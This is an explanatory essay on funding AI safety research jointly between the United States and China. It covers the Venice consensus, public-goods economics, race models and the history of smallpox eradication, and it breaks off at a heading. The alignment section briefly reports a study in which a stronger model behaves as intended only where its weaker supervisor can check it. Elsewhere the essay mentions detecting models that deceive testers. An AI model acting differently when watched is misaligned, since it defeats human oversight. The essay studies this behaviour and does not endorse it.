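# Organizing AI safety research as a shared public good among geopolitical rivals

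## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, deliberate misuse or loss of human control. Since 2024, some leading computer scientists from China and the West have proposed that rival powers, above all the United States and China, jointly fund part of this research and share the results. These countries would still compete to build the most capable systems. Supporters can point to smallpox as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union helped eradicate it during the Cold War.

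A detailed version of the proposal came out of the third International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Venice in September 2024. The series brings together senior AI scientists from both sides, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. According to *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, an AI safety group in Beijing and Singapore, the participants and signatories also included people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the American developer Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They were experts who had no power to commit the American or Chinese government to anything.

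IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked governments to make AI safety a "cooperative area" for scholars and engineers, separate from the contest over capabilities. States, philanthropists and companies would pay into a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, and independent researchers around the world would do the work. The funds would in time grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, but the final text gives neither a number nor a rule for dividing the cost. The copy of the statement in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the magazine of the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, puts the fraction at a third. Two months before that meeting, at a Shanghai forum organized by Concordia AI, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University had suggested 10% and Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao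 Tong University a third.

The money would go to basic safety research and to verification, which means checking whether claims about an AI system or the computing power behind it are true. Under the Venice plan, a government could confirm that a developer's test results are real and its promised safeguards are in place without seeing the developer's secrets. Later, governments might check each other's claims in the same way, including declarations of large training runs. The methods would range from outside audits to software logs and mechanisms on the chips.

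The signatories also wanted regulation. National authorities would agree on model registration, incident reports and "tripwires", or warning signs that trigger action, and developers would have to make a detailed case that a powerful system is safe before releasing it. But the signatories conceded that the science needed to control very advanced AI does not yet exist, which is why the plan puts so much emphasis on research.

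### What the researchers would work on

An AI model is a trained program that answers questions, writes code or carries out other tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as newer ones appear. The Venice signatories proposed heavier requirements for models above set capability thresholds and only limited testing for the rest.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. One difficulty is that a system may behave well where its supervisor can check it and badly elsewhere. Concordia AI reported that researchers at Renmin University and WeChat AI studied a small version of this problem in 2024 by having a weaker model supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system that knows more than they do. When some of the stronger model's training aims conflicted,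 it could behave as intended in areas the weaker model knew about and differently in areas the weaker model did not.

Evaluation is testing an AI system to learn what it can do and how it behaves, including whether it can cause serious harm. In 2024, for example, ten institutions in China, the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore built SciSafeEval, a test with 31,840 questions in chemistry, biology, medicine and physics, on topics such as toxic compounds and viruses. It also includes attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Some governments run AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks, though several have changed their names.

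### Public goods and the case for paying together

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. A public good is neither, and a global public good benefits the whole world. The examples in this table come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025), the most direct attempt to apply the concept to AI safety.

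| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: fish stocks in the ocean |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: the eradication of a disease |

AI safety involves private, club and public goods. The inputs (chips, money and the time of a small pool of specialists) are private goods. A safety method that a company keeps to itself is a club good, because others could use it without depleting it but the company excludes them. The method becomes a public good once the company publishes it. Blomquist and colleagues expect most safety knowledge to end up public, because open papers and open-source code have been the norm in the field. But companies and governments can abandon that norm when the stakes rise.

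The argument for joint funding is that a company pays the full cost of a safety measure, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. A company can also free ride, benefiting from safety measures that others pay for. If enough companies reason this way, total spending on safety falls short of what everyone would prefer, though the argument doesn't establish by how much.

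Governments face the same temptation and a worse one. Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by holding back, whatever the other does, though both would gain if neither held back. A state may hesitate to spend money on safety because it fears that its rival will spend the same money on offensive AI or economic advantage. Blomquist and colleagues also mention a way out, drawn from the economist Mancur Olson, which is that a state with enough at stake may find it worthwhile to supply a public good even if nobody else contributes. If that holds for the United States or China, some safety research will get done without an agreement, and the case for a joint fund has to rest on what the two would do beyond that.

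### One phrase, several goods

People who call AI safety a global public good do not all mean the same good. The earliest of the main texts is a Chinese working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, which Wang, Jia and colleagues released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. According to a summary by Blomquist and colleagues, the report defines the good as the capacity to govern AI, meaning policies, institutions and practical know-how that one country can work out and others can adopt, as they did with aviation safety. Safety is one part of that capacity, along with reliability and fairness. The summary is probably fair, since Kai Jia and Jing Zhao appear to have worked on both papers.

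The Venice signatories meant something more technical by a public good, namely methods for making a system safe and for checking that it is. On September 22, 2024, two weeks after Venice, 21 researchers and policy experts signed a third text after a meeting at United Nations headquarters. That text, the Institute for Advanced Study's *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), starts from the need for a shared understanding of what AI can do and what risks it poses. The public good here is scientific knowledge of the kind an international panel might assemble from published work.

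These differences do not follow national lines. Bengio convened the Venice meeting and co-sponsored the Manhattan Declaration within the same month, and three of the declaration's signatories were Chinese. Informed Futures' *AI experts put forward the Manhattan Declaration* lists ten principles, including "Fostering AI as a global public good". This principle calls for sharing AI itself rather than just safety research, and governments have been becoming less willing to share it. Blomquist and colleagues cite American moves in January 2025 to restrict the transfer of AI technology abroad.

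In Chinese usage, a "public good" can also mean something a great power provides to others, which needs no joint fund. Liu and Xu (2025), in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (roughly, "China's plan and strategic practice for advancing global AI safety governance"), for example, count a growing supply of "AI safety public goods" among China's contributions to the world.

Rivals would have to contribute something different to each good. To share a method, a laboratory must reveal how it does something, and the method may have uses beyond safety. A shared risk assessment can draw largely on public information. Governing capacity takes trained people and working institutions in each country, and Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that this expertise may be so scarce that one country's use of it leaves less for others. Programs to build this capacity can also easily expand into general cooperation on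 AI. The capacity-building plan that China announced at the United Nations in September 2024 included joint risk assessments, Concordia AI reported, but focused mainly on cooperation with developing countries on building and using AI.

Blomquist and colleagues do not choose among these meanings. Their paper is conceptual, presents no new data, and offers a research agenda instead of a recommendation. Its most useful contribution is to distinguish the good itself from the tools that produce it. A world in which AI systems do not run out of control is plainly a public good, like a stable climate, because nobody can be excluded from it and one country's safety does not reduce another's. The tools (methods, tests, standards, trained staff) may not be public goods.

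This exposes a gap in the Venice argument. The signatories reason that the risks are global, so safety is a global public good, so states should pay for research together. The harm is global, but the funds would buy tools that prevent it only if developers in both countries adopt them. An American laboratory could publish an excellent method that Chinese developers ignore, or the reverse. The method would be a public good in the economist's sense, but the world would be hardly any safer. The Venice plan addresses this with rules for developers and verification methods, but these depend on political agreement as well as research.

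The label "global public good" has also drawn doubts, including several from Blomquist and colleagues. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that build frontier models may find it easier to avoid theirs. Companies that expect to give away their safety results may do less safety work. Poorer countries feared in climate negotiations that common limits would hold back their growth, and they may suspect the same of common safety rules. These doubts don't show that joint research is a bad idea, but they suggest that calling safety a global public good resolves fewer questions than the label's popularity implies.

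### Parallel work and joint work

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation, another loose term, into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, the parties recognize shared views or agree on common goals, then pursue them separately. In collaboration, they do the work jointly. The paper's example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common aims for AI without starting a joint project. Its example of collaboration is a testing exercise that the American and British AI safety institutes ran together. Scholars do not agree on these terms, as the paper notes, but the distinction is practical because joint work exposes each side to the other in ways that separate work does not.

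Much of the Venice plan needs only coordination. Each government could register models, collect incident reports and even finance alignment research at home, as long as researchers published the results. Verification is harder to do alone, because a government has little reason to trust a checking method that its rival designed. The signatories therefore asked for international teams to develop such methods and try to break them.

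Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued at the Shanghai forum for starting with modest steps, an approach he called "safety in parallel" as opposed to "safety by agreement". According to Concordia AI, he doubted that national leaders could reach a deal quickly and wanted technical and policy experts in both countries to compare good practice first, which might make a later deal easier.

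Some historical cases fit neither activity well. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues rightly count this as cooperation, but one side did the work and gave the other the result, which requires no common budget and very little trust. The United States did this because an accident on the Soviet side would have been a disaster for both countries.

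### The two rivals and the question to test

The United States and China are the leading AI powers in late 2026, as they were when Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025. The strongest models open to the public come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese and trail by some months. China has also been building institutions. In July 2026, Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Around the same time, a new World AI Cooperation Organization was taking shape in the city, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI was releasing its Kimi K3 model. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, suggested that the timing of the release looked coordinated. It also described rising tension, including tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures against frontier models. Less than a year earlier,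 at the 2025 summit of Asia-Pacific economies, Xi had spoken of "good prospects for cooperation" with the United States in AI and other fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

The question is whether two rival governments could fund and share research on alignment, evaluation and verification, keep it going when relations are bad, and both benefit. The economic part of the answer concerns when a state gains by paying for work that its rival will also use. The historical evidence includes smallpox eradication, in which both superpowers took part, and the international crop research network, which developed without the Soviet Union. Archives hold details of who paid for such programmes and who controlled them. Technical analysis can help identify which safety results a rival could use to build more powerful systems. There is also a growing record of what American and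 Chinese researchers and officials already do together, and there are designs for an institution that might one day run a joint programme.

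## When rivals gain from paying for shared research

Suppose a unit of safety research costs 10 and is worth 7 to each of two rival powers, whoever pays for it. Neither will buy it alone, because that would mean spending 10 to get 7. But the unit is worth 14 to the two of them together, which is more than it costs. If each power buys one unit and they share the results, each spends 10 and gets two units worth 7 apiece, a gain of 4.

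In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson set out the rule for how much of a public good to supply. A buyer of a private good should keep buying until the next unit is worth only what it costs. Everyone uses the same unit of a public good at once, so supply is efficient when the next unit's combined value to all users equals its cost. A government that counts only its own benefit therefore stops buying too early.

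The 7 is invented, and nobody could replace it with a real figure today. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how to pace AI development, points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. The arithmetic can therefore show the direction of the incentives, but not how big a joint fund should be. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that companies undersupply safety research and offers compulsory insurance as one remedy, since it could push developers into something close to a joint research venture. That remedy depends on a legislature with power over the companies, and no institution has that power over the United States and China.

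Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups with a shared interest often fail to act on it. In the example, the two powers face a prisoner's dilemma. If only one pays, it loses 3 and its rival gains 7. Each power does better by holding back whether its rival pays (7 rather than 4) or not (0 rather than −3), so neither pays.

Repetition can change this. Suppose each power keeps paying as long as the other does and stops for good after one lapse. A power that cheats then gets 7 once instead of 4 every round. It will keep paying if it values the next round at least 43% as much as the current one. Governments that expect the arrangement to last would meet that threshold easily, but those that expect the next crisis to end it would struggle to.

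The exception is what Olson called a "privileged group", in which one member gains enough to pay for the good alone. If a unit of research costs 10 and is worth 11 to the leading power, that power will buy it anyway and its rival will use it for free. Research worth less than 5 to each power isn't worth buying even jointly. A fund shared by two equally placed powers therefore helps only with research worth between 5 and 10 to each. A good deal of alignment work may fall above that range, because developers already want their products to follow instructions. Blomquist and colleagues add that a privileged power may supply safety on its own terms, through standards that protect its technological lead, and that such uncoordinated moves could still contribute to a race.

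### Discovery and adoption

In the example, the contributions add up, as they do in some safety work. Ten thousand attempts to break a model's safeguards will find more holes than five thousand. But Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to other public goods combine differently. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets the level that the smallest contributor provides, while with a best-shot good, everyone gets the level that the largest provides. Scott Barrett applied the same division to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), where he called best-shot goods "single best effort".

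Discovering a safety technique is a best-effort good, because once one laboratory has a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its testers, a second laboratory adds little by finding the same thing. If both powers in the example spend 10 on the same discovery, each gets a benefit of 7, for a net loss of 3. If they split the cost of one attempt, each pays 5 and comes out ahead by 2. Pooling the work avoids duplication as well as discouraging free riding, though when research is uncertain, it can be worth paying two teams to try different approaches.

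Free riding should be worst for best-shot goods, because anyone who expects somebody else to succeed can wait. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players who chose their contributions in turn. As they expected, free riding was greatest for best-shot goods and least for weakest-link goods. Experimental subjects are very different from governments, but AI companies may face a similar temptation. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a model in which a firm may delay entering a market to learn from its rivals' experiments.

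Getting every frontier developer to use a safety technique is closer to a weakest-link good. A sea wall protects an island only as well as its lowest stretch, and one uncontrolled AI system could do harm everywhere even if every other developer had been careful. Smallpox eradication fits the category better, because a single country where the disease survived could have prevented eradication for everyone. With AI, each developer that adopts a safeguard removes one source of danger, even if others refuse.

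Suppose that adopting a technique costs each power 3 and brings each 7, but only if both adopt it. A power that holds back gets nothing, so it can't free ride. Each will adopt if it trusts the other to do the same, leaving both 4 ahead, and verification could provide that assurance. But a developer that skips a costly safeguard may also release its product sooner and win customers. If that is worth 5, more than the 4 from adopting together, each power does better by skipping the safeguard whatever the other does, and they face a prisoner's dilemma again.

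A research fund mainly supports the discovery of safety techniques. It helps with adoption only if it makes a technique so cheap, or so useful in its own right, that developers have little reason to refuse it. Otherwise, the power that cares more about safety may have to subsidize adoption by the one that cares less.

### When the follower gains more

So far both powers have gained equally. Now let one of them lead in AI, and let the shared research also help the follower build more capable systems. This capability spillover moves 5 from the leader to the follower. If each still pays 10, the leader ends up at −1 and refuses, even though the two together gain as much as before. The follower would have netted 9. A different division of the cost can rescue the deal:

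| Arrangement | Leader nets | Follower nets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pays | 0 | 0 |
| Each pays 10, no spillover | 4 | 4 |
| Each pays 10, spillover of 5 | −1 | 9 |
| Leader pays 8, follower pays 12, spillover of 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Leader pays 5, follower pays 15, spillover of 5 | 4 | 4 |

Any split in which the leader pays between 1 and 9 of the total 20 leaves both better off than no deal, but some of these splits would be fragile. Under the 8–12 split, a leader that stops paying and sharing for one round still gets 8.4 from the research that the follower's 12 buys. To prefer the steady gain of 1 per round from staying in the deal, the leader must value the next round at least about 88% as much as the current one. Under the 5–15 split, the minimum is 62%. A leader that barely profits from a joint programme is likely to leave it when relations worsen.

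The size of the spillover matters more than any of this. Bucknall and colleagues separate the fear that joint safety research will advance AI capabilities everywhere from the fear that it will help a rival catch up. Only the second involves a transfer from leader to follower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that some safety advances offer little competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. For such research, the 5 shrinks towards zero and an equal split works again. The comparison slightly understates the risk, since neither aircraft maker fears that the other will turn a safety lesson into a weapon.

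A rival can also gain from a shared result that contains no useful method. A laboratory can warn others about a dangerous capability only after seeing evidence of it, so a warning gives rivals a clue about the laboratory's progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a model in which the rival sometimes responds by bringing forward its next research investment. This hurts the most advanced laboratories most, so they withhold warnings more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but makes each one more likely to prompt this response. Adding a narrower, confidential channel can make the response less likely.

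The follower could make its larger contribution through restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race in which the leader shares technology it has already tested and the follower agrees not to race for the most powerful kind. The paper compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear energy. Spillover wrecked the deal in the example, but here it is what the leader offers in exchange for restraint. Regular cash payments would work less well, because a leader that got far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying, and the follower would know this from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to threaten to race again.

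Whether the leader and the laggard cooperate depends on how far apart they are. In one of Stafford and Trager's cases, where the stakes are high, both sides cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader stops sharing. The model covers technology sharing in general and leaves out spending on safety. The bargain also requires the laggard to give up the main prize, which would be a large concession for China.

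### The dispute over relative gains

A leader that gains from a deal may still refuse it because the follower gains more. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, political scientists disagreed about how much this matters. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states with no central authority above them fear what a partner might later do with a larger share of the gains. He wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds the gap. The coefficient k is larger between enemies than between friends.

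Under the 8–12 split the follower nets 6 more than the leader, so a leader with k above one-sixth refuses. If k is 1 for both powers, the leader's payment has to fall between about 3.7 and 6.3, rather than between 1 and 9. A deal is still possible, but the two sides have to agree on a payment within a narrower range, and neither can measure the spillover well. Without spillover, an equal split leaves no gap, so k makes no difference. Concern about relative gains is therefore a weak objection to joint safety research in general, but a much stronger one to research that also helps a rival catch up.

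Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation most when there are only two states. When there are several of similar size, a state that rejects a beneficial deal falls behind all the others that accept one. Robert Powell argued in the same year that states care about relative gains when a rival could use them to make war worthwhile. If war would still do the rival more harm than good, a state can accept a deal that benefits it even when the rival gains more.

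Snidal's point gives little reassurance here, since two countries build most of the world's frontier models. On Powell's account, nuclear weapons should make small gaps tolerable because they make a war between the United States and China ruinous, but a government that expects AI to bring a decisive military advantage will worry about any gain in its rival's capability. Powell's account is probably more useful than Snidal's for choosing projects, because it focuses on what a rival could do with a particular result.

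### When safer technology invites more risk

All of this holds only if a good safety result makes the world safer once both sides have it. In some models of technology races, it may not, because people may take more risk once an activity becomes safer, like a driver who speeds up after fitting better brakes. This is called risk compensation.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing for a decisive strategic advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and luck determines when it reaches the next. In every period it can wait, deploy the most capable version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most capable version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hit both states. The harm to a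 state is 0 if it wins, 1 if there is a disaster, and an amount between 0 and 1, called enmity, if it loses, so even bitter rivals would rather lose than suffer a disaster. At the highest level of knowledge the danger disappears, which gives both states a reason to wait.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. When the most capable version's risk is above about 20%, two states tied at the middle level of knowledge both deploy the weaker version, but below 20% they deploy the most capable one. A discovery that cuts the most capable version's risk from 21% to 19% can therefore raise the risk of each deployment from 5% to 19%. Once the most capable version's risk is below about 17%, both states deploy the best version they have at every stage, even when one is behind, so further safety improvements lower the overall risk.

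Sharing a safety result helps if states are already deploying their most capable systems, or if the result is big enough to outweigh the extra risks they take in response. Bitter rivals are more likely to be deploying those systems already, so a modest improvement is more likely to help them than cautious rivals. Still, more enmity never lowers the overall risk in the model and often raises it. Stafford and colleagues suggest sometimes holding back results until they reduce the danger substantially, or concentrating on making a less powerful version safer so that states will choose it instead.

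These results are probably so sharp partly because there are few versions to choose from, which makes behaviour change in jumps. Trager, Dafoe and three colleagues also built a model in which companies trade safety against performance more smoothly. According to Modeling Cooperation's summary of it, *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But total risk rises only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and the winner of the race is determined in a particular way, a combination that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice. When companies are already at the limit of performance, safety improvements always reduce risk. For the backers of a joint fund, the usual danger may therefore be that shared research achieves less than they hope, rather than that it increases risk.

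If a joint fund pays for safety work that developers would have done anyway, they can spend the savings on building faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of highly capable AI, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depending on how many firms compete. This is another reason to avoid spending joint money on research that developers would pay for themselves.

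Spillover to a laggard can raise or lower the shared danger. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that is behind but still capable of winning will cut corners if it hates losing enough. Helping it catch up can make it more careful, because it can then compete with technology it understands better. A state with no real chance of winning tends to stay out of the race, but help may bring it in. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players were also more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Spillover could therefore shrink a leader's lead and still lower its risk of disaster, though few governments would want to test this.

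### Safety progress and the choice to slow down

A more recent paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is more hopeful about shared safety progress. It models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a standstill up to a fixed top speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant fraction g of that top speed. Both companies risk a disaster that would end all their profits, but only while the more capable one is above the threshold.

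The outcome depends on how the hazard, or rate of disaster, compares with two cutoffs. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a joint pace within the safety threshold, and they race. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, the companies may pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other.

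With α = 2, β = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.3 above the threshold, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when safety advances at half the top speed, so the companies race. When safety advances at nine-tenths of the top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so they pace instead. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, which is risk compensation again, but it also shrinks the advantage of racing over keeping to the threshold. In this model, the second effect is stronger.

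However, racing can continue even when safety advances at nearly the top speed, if the hazard grows gradually with distance above the threshold instead of jumping to a fixed level. The model also treats safety progress as free, so the result covers the effects of successful research but not whether rivals would pay for it. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

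Other modellers doubt that a shared danger restrains anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the risk of catastrophe affects both players' payoffs equally and cancels out when each decides whether to deploy first, so a greater danger does not slow the race. The models seem to disagree about whether slowing down protects the side that does it. Restraint gains nothing if the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, but it can be worthwhile if the rival is likely to slow down too.

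A side that slows down therefore needs to see what its rival is doing, and the Venice plan would pay for research on how to do that. But modest improvements in monitoring may not help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study companies that cannot restart once they have stopped and are unsure whether their rival is rational enough to stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can lead each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither goes first. Early stopping returns only when detection becomes faster still. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where companies can resume after a pause, faster detection never makes pacing harder. This assumption is closer to how AI development works, since a laboratory can restart a training run it has halted.

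## Smallpox eradication by the United States, the Soviet Union and the World Health Organization

Smallpox was a viral disease whose most common form killed about a third of the people who caught it. In 1967 it still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Organization (WHO) certified that the disease was gone. No other campaign to eradicate a human disease has succeeded.

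Eradication is a weakest-link good, meaning that it fails if the disease persists in any one country. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore each had a reason to pay for vaccination wherever smallpox remained. This was already true in 1958, when the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign, but the campaign received little funding until 1967.

The fullest accounts are *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010), by the historian Manela, which draws on American government and WHO archives, and WHO's official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), by Frank Fenner, Donald Henderson, Isao Arita and two others. Henderson ran the programme for eleven years and Arita succeeded him, so the official history has the best figures, but it was also written by participants describing their own success.

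### A Soviet proposal without money

WHO's first director-general, Brock Chisholm, asked for a worldwide smallpox campaign in 1953, before the Soviet proposal. It would have cost about $131,000 a year. Delegates from the United States, Britain, India and several other countries regarded smallpox as a regional or local problem, and the plan was not approved. In 1955 WHO's members agreed, almost without dissent, to try to eradicate malaria, a goal that was far more expensive and less likely to be achieved. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues) attributes this partly to the careers of the officials involved. Many had started out in mosquito control and were more excited by the new insecticide DDT than by a vaccine that doctors had used for 150 years.

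The Soviet Union missed these debates because it had withdrawn from WHO in 1948. When it returned, its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, went to the 1958 World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, with a plan to eradicate smallpox within ten years. He opened his presentation in Minneapolis with a letter from Thomas Jefferson to the inventor of the vaccine. Compulsory vaccination had ended the disease's regular spread inside the Soviet Union by 1936, but travellers kept bringing it back from Iran and Afghanistan. Manela writes of hundreds of such cases a year, while the official history gives a lower figure of 537 between 1950 and 1957. Either way, Zhdanov could argue that eradicating smallpox in the remaining countries would cost less than guarding against imported cases for ever. He offered 25 million doses a year of freeze-dried vaccine, which stays potent in hot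 climates.

He also had a political motive. The United States paid for much of the malaria campaign, and the Soviet Union had no role in it. Soviet officials saw the campaign as a way for Washington to gain influence in poor countries. Manela describes the smallpox plan as an attempt to take the lead in international health.

The assembly adopted the goal unanimously in 1959. WHO's director-general estimated that 977 million people lived in affected countries and that vaccinating them would cost ten cents each, or $97.7 million. WHO's smallpox budget for 1960 was $190,640. According to Fenner and colleagues, nobody in the debate mentioned the gap. For several years the programme had between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field.

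American delegates had said nothing during the 1959 discussion. Washington thought that if the Soviets wanted to show enthusiasm for international health, they could help pay for the work against malaria. From 1958 to 1966, donors gave about $15.8 million to WHO's special account for malaria and $0.9 million to the one for smallpox. But American indifference may have softened earlier than Manela suggests. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2019) reports that in 1963 an American delegate proposed putting $10 million for smallpox into WHO's regular budget, but the proposal was defeated.

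By then the malaria campaign was in trouble. It relied on spraying DDT to kill the mosquitoes that carry the parasite, but the spraying made resistant mosquitoes more common and harmed wildlife. Smallpox had no insect carrier and no animal host, nearly everyone who caught it had an obvious rash, and one vaccination gave long protection. The malaria campaign's failure therefore made smallpox look like the better target, but it also left donors wary of eradication in general. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, gave the smallpox programme $427,878 up to 1972 and nothing afterwards, because it had decided not to back another eradication attempt.

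### The American reversal and the budget vote

American health specialists came to support smallpox eradication before politicians did. In 1962, an official of the US Public Health Service asked colleagues which disease to eradicate. Several named smallpox, and one wrote that it would be good to prove "just once" that people could eradicate a disease.

Political conditions in 1965 encouraged the United States to support smallpox eradication. The Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries, the United Nations had declared an International Cooperation Year, and WHO had chosen smallpox as the theme of its annual health day. Officials suggested that President Lyndon Johnson make a suitable statement. On May 18 he announced that the United States was ready to work with other countries to end smallpox by 1975, but he promised no money. Manela argues that smallpox offered a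 cheap and uncontroversial way to look cooperative. At home, the administration also defended foreign health work as a weapon in the Cold War, arguing that communism thrived on disease and poverty.

The disease was also a nuisance to Americans. The Science History Institute, an American museum and library, describes two scares from around this time. A boy with smallpox flew from Brazil to New York and took a train to Toronto. Later, health officials in Washington traced and vaccinated all the contacts of a visitor from Ghana who turned out not to have the disease.

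The United States opposed the budget that funded smallpox eradication. In 1966 WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, included $2.4 million for smallpox in a budget that raised the organization's total spending by 16%. Candau had made his career in malaria control and feared that a second failure would ruin WHO's reputation. Manela thinks he expected the rich countries to object, and he offered to cut the smallpox item when they did. Delegates from poorer countries took the original figure as a sincere proposal and liked it. The assembly rejected French and American proposals for a lower ceiling and passed the full budget by only a few votes more than the required two-thirds, the narrowest margin for any WHO budget. Bhattacharya and Campani found that the support came from African, South American, Scandinavian and eastern European countries, while a British delegate wanted to limit smallpox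 spending to $1 million.

The Science History Institute says American delegates were instructed to support a smallpox budget without openly supporting eradication. That is hard to reconcile with Johnson's public statement or with the American attempt to cap the budget. Manela's account, which cites diplomatic cables from the time, is more convincing. The programme's leaders also remembered Candau differently. Arita recalled him defending smallpox eradication before WHO's executive board in 1966, whereas Henderson recalled him working against it behind the scenes.

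### How the two sides worked together

WHO officials wanted an American to run the programme because the United States had called for eradication and could then be held responsible for the result. Henderson came from the American public health agency CDC (then the Communicable Disease Center, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention), which continued to pay his salary. The Soviets protested that the programme had been their idea and that a Russian should lead it.

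Henderson needed Soviet vaccine, so at the next assembly he approached Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation. Venediktov told him that the Soviets had "checked you out", had concluded that he was an honest scientist, and would support him fully. Venediktov could not officially promise vaccine for more than a year at a time, but he explained that once a Soviet economic plan contained a production quota, factories were likely to meet it every year. In the repeated game described in the previous section, cooperation depends on each side expecting the other to continue cooperating, and the factory quota supported that expectation better than the formal promise did.

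Vaccine quality was a more delicate matter. When WHO accepted the first Soviet gift in 1958, Milton Siegel, an American official on its staff, added a clause requiring all donated vaccine to be of acceptable quality. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, by Fenner and colleagues, reports that a 1967 survey found that many laboratories never checked whether their vaccine was stable, and that some judged its strength by vaccinating a group of young children. Vaccine from some industrialized countries also failed the international standard. WHO began testing every donor's batches, with a Dutch public health institute doing much of the work, and applied the rule even to vaccine that one government gave directly to another.

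When some Soviet vaccine proved faulty, Henderson raised the problem privately with his Soviet counterparts and worked with them on quality controls. In a confidential 1968 memorandum, he told WHO colleagues that such problems should "not be openly discussed". The general rule probably helped him as much as his tact did. The rule was nearly ten years old and covered every donor, and neither superpower ran the Dutch laboratory, so a failed test did not have to look like an American accusation.

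The Soviets had vetted Henderson, and when they wanted more of their own people in the programme, he went to Moscow to help review candidates. A Moscow virus institute and the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of field specimens, so both countries saw evidence of where smallpox survived.

The superpowers also pressured third countries together. Before each assembly, Henderson briefed both delegations and relied on them to keep smallpox on the agenda, where he could embarrass governments that were making little progress. American and Soviet diplomats pressed reluctant health officials in affected countries. A government that stalled would have found it hard to play one superpower off against the other.

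#### Tied money and flexible money

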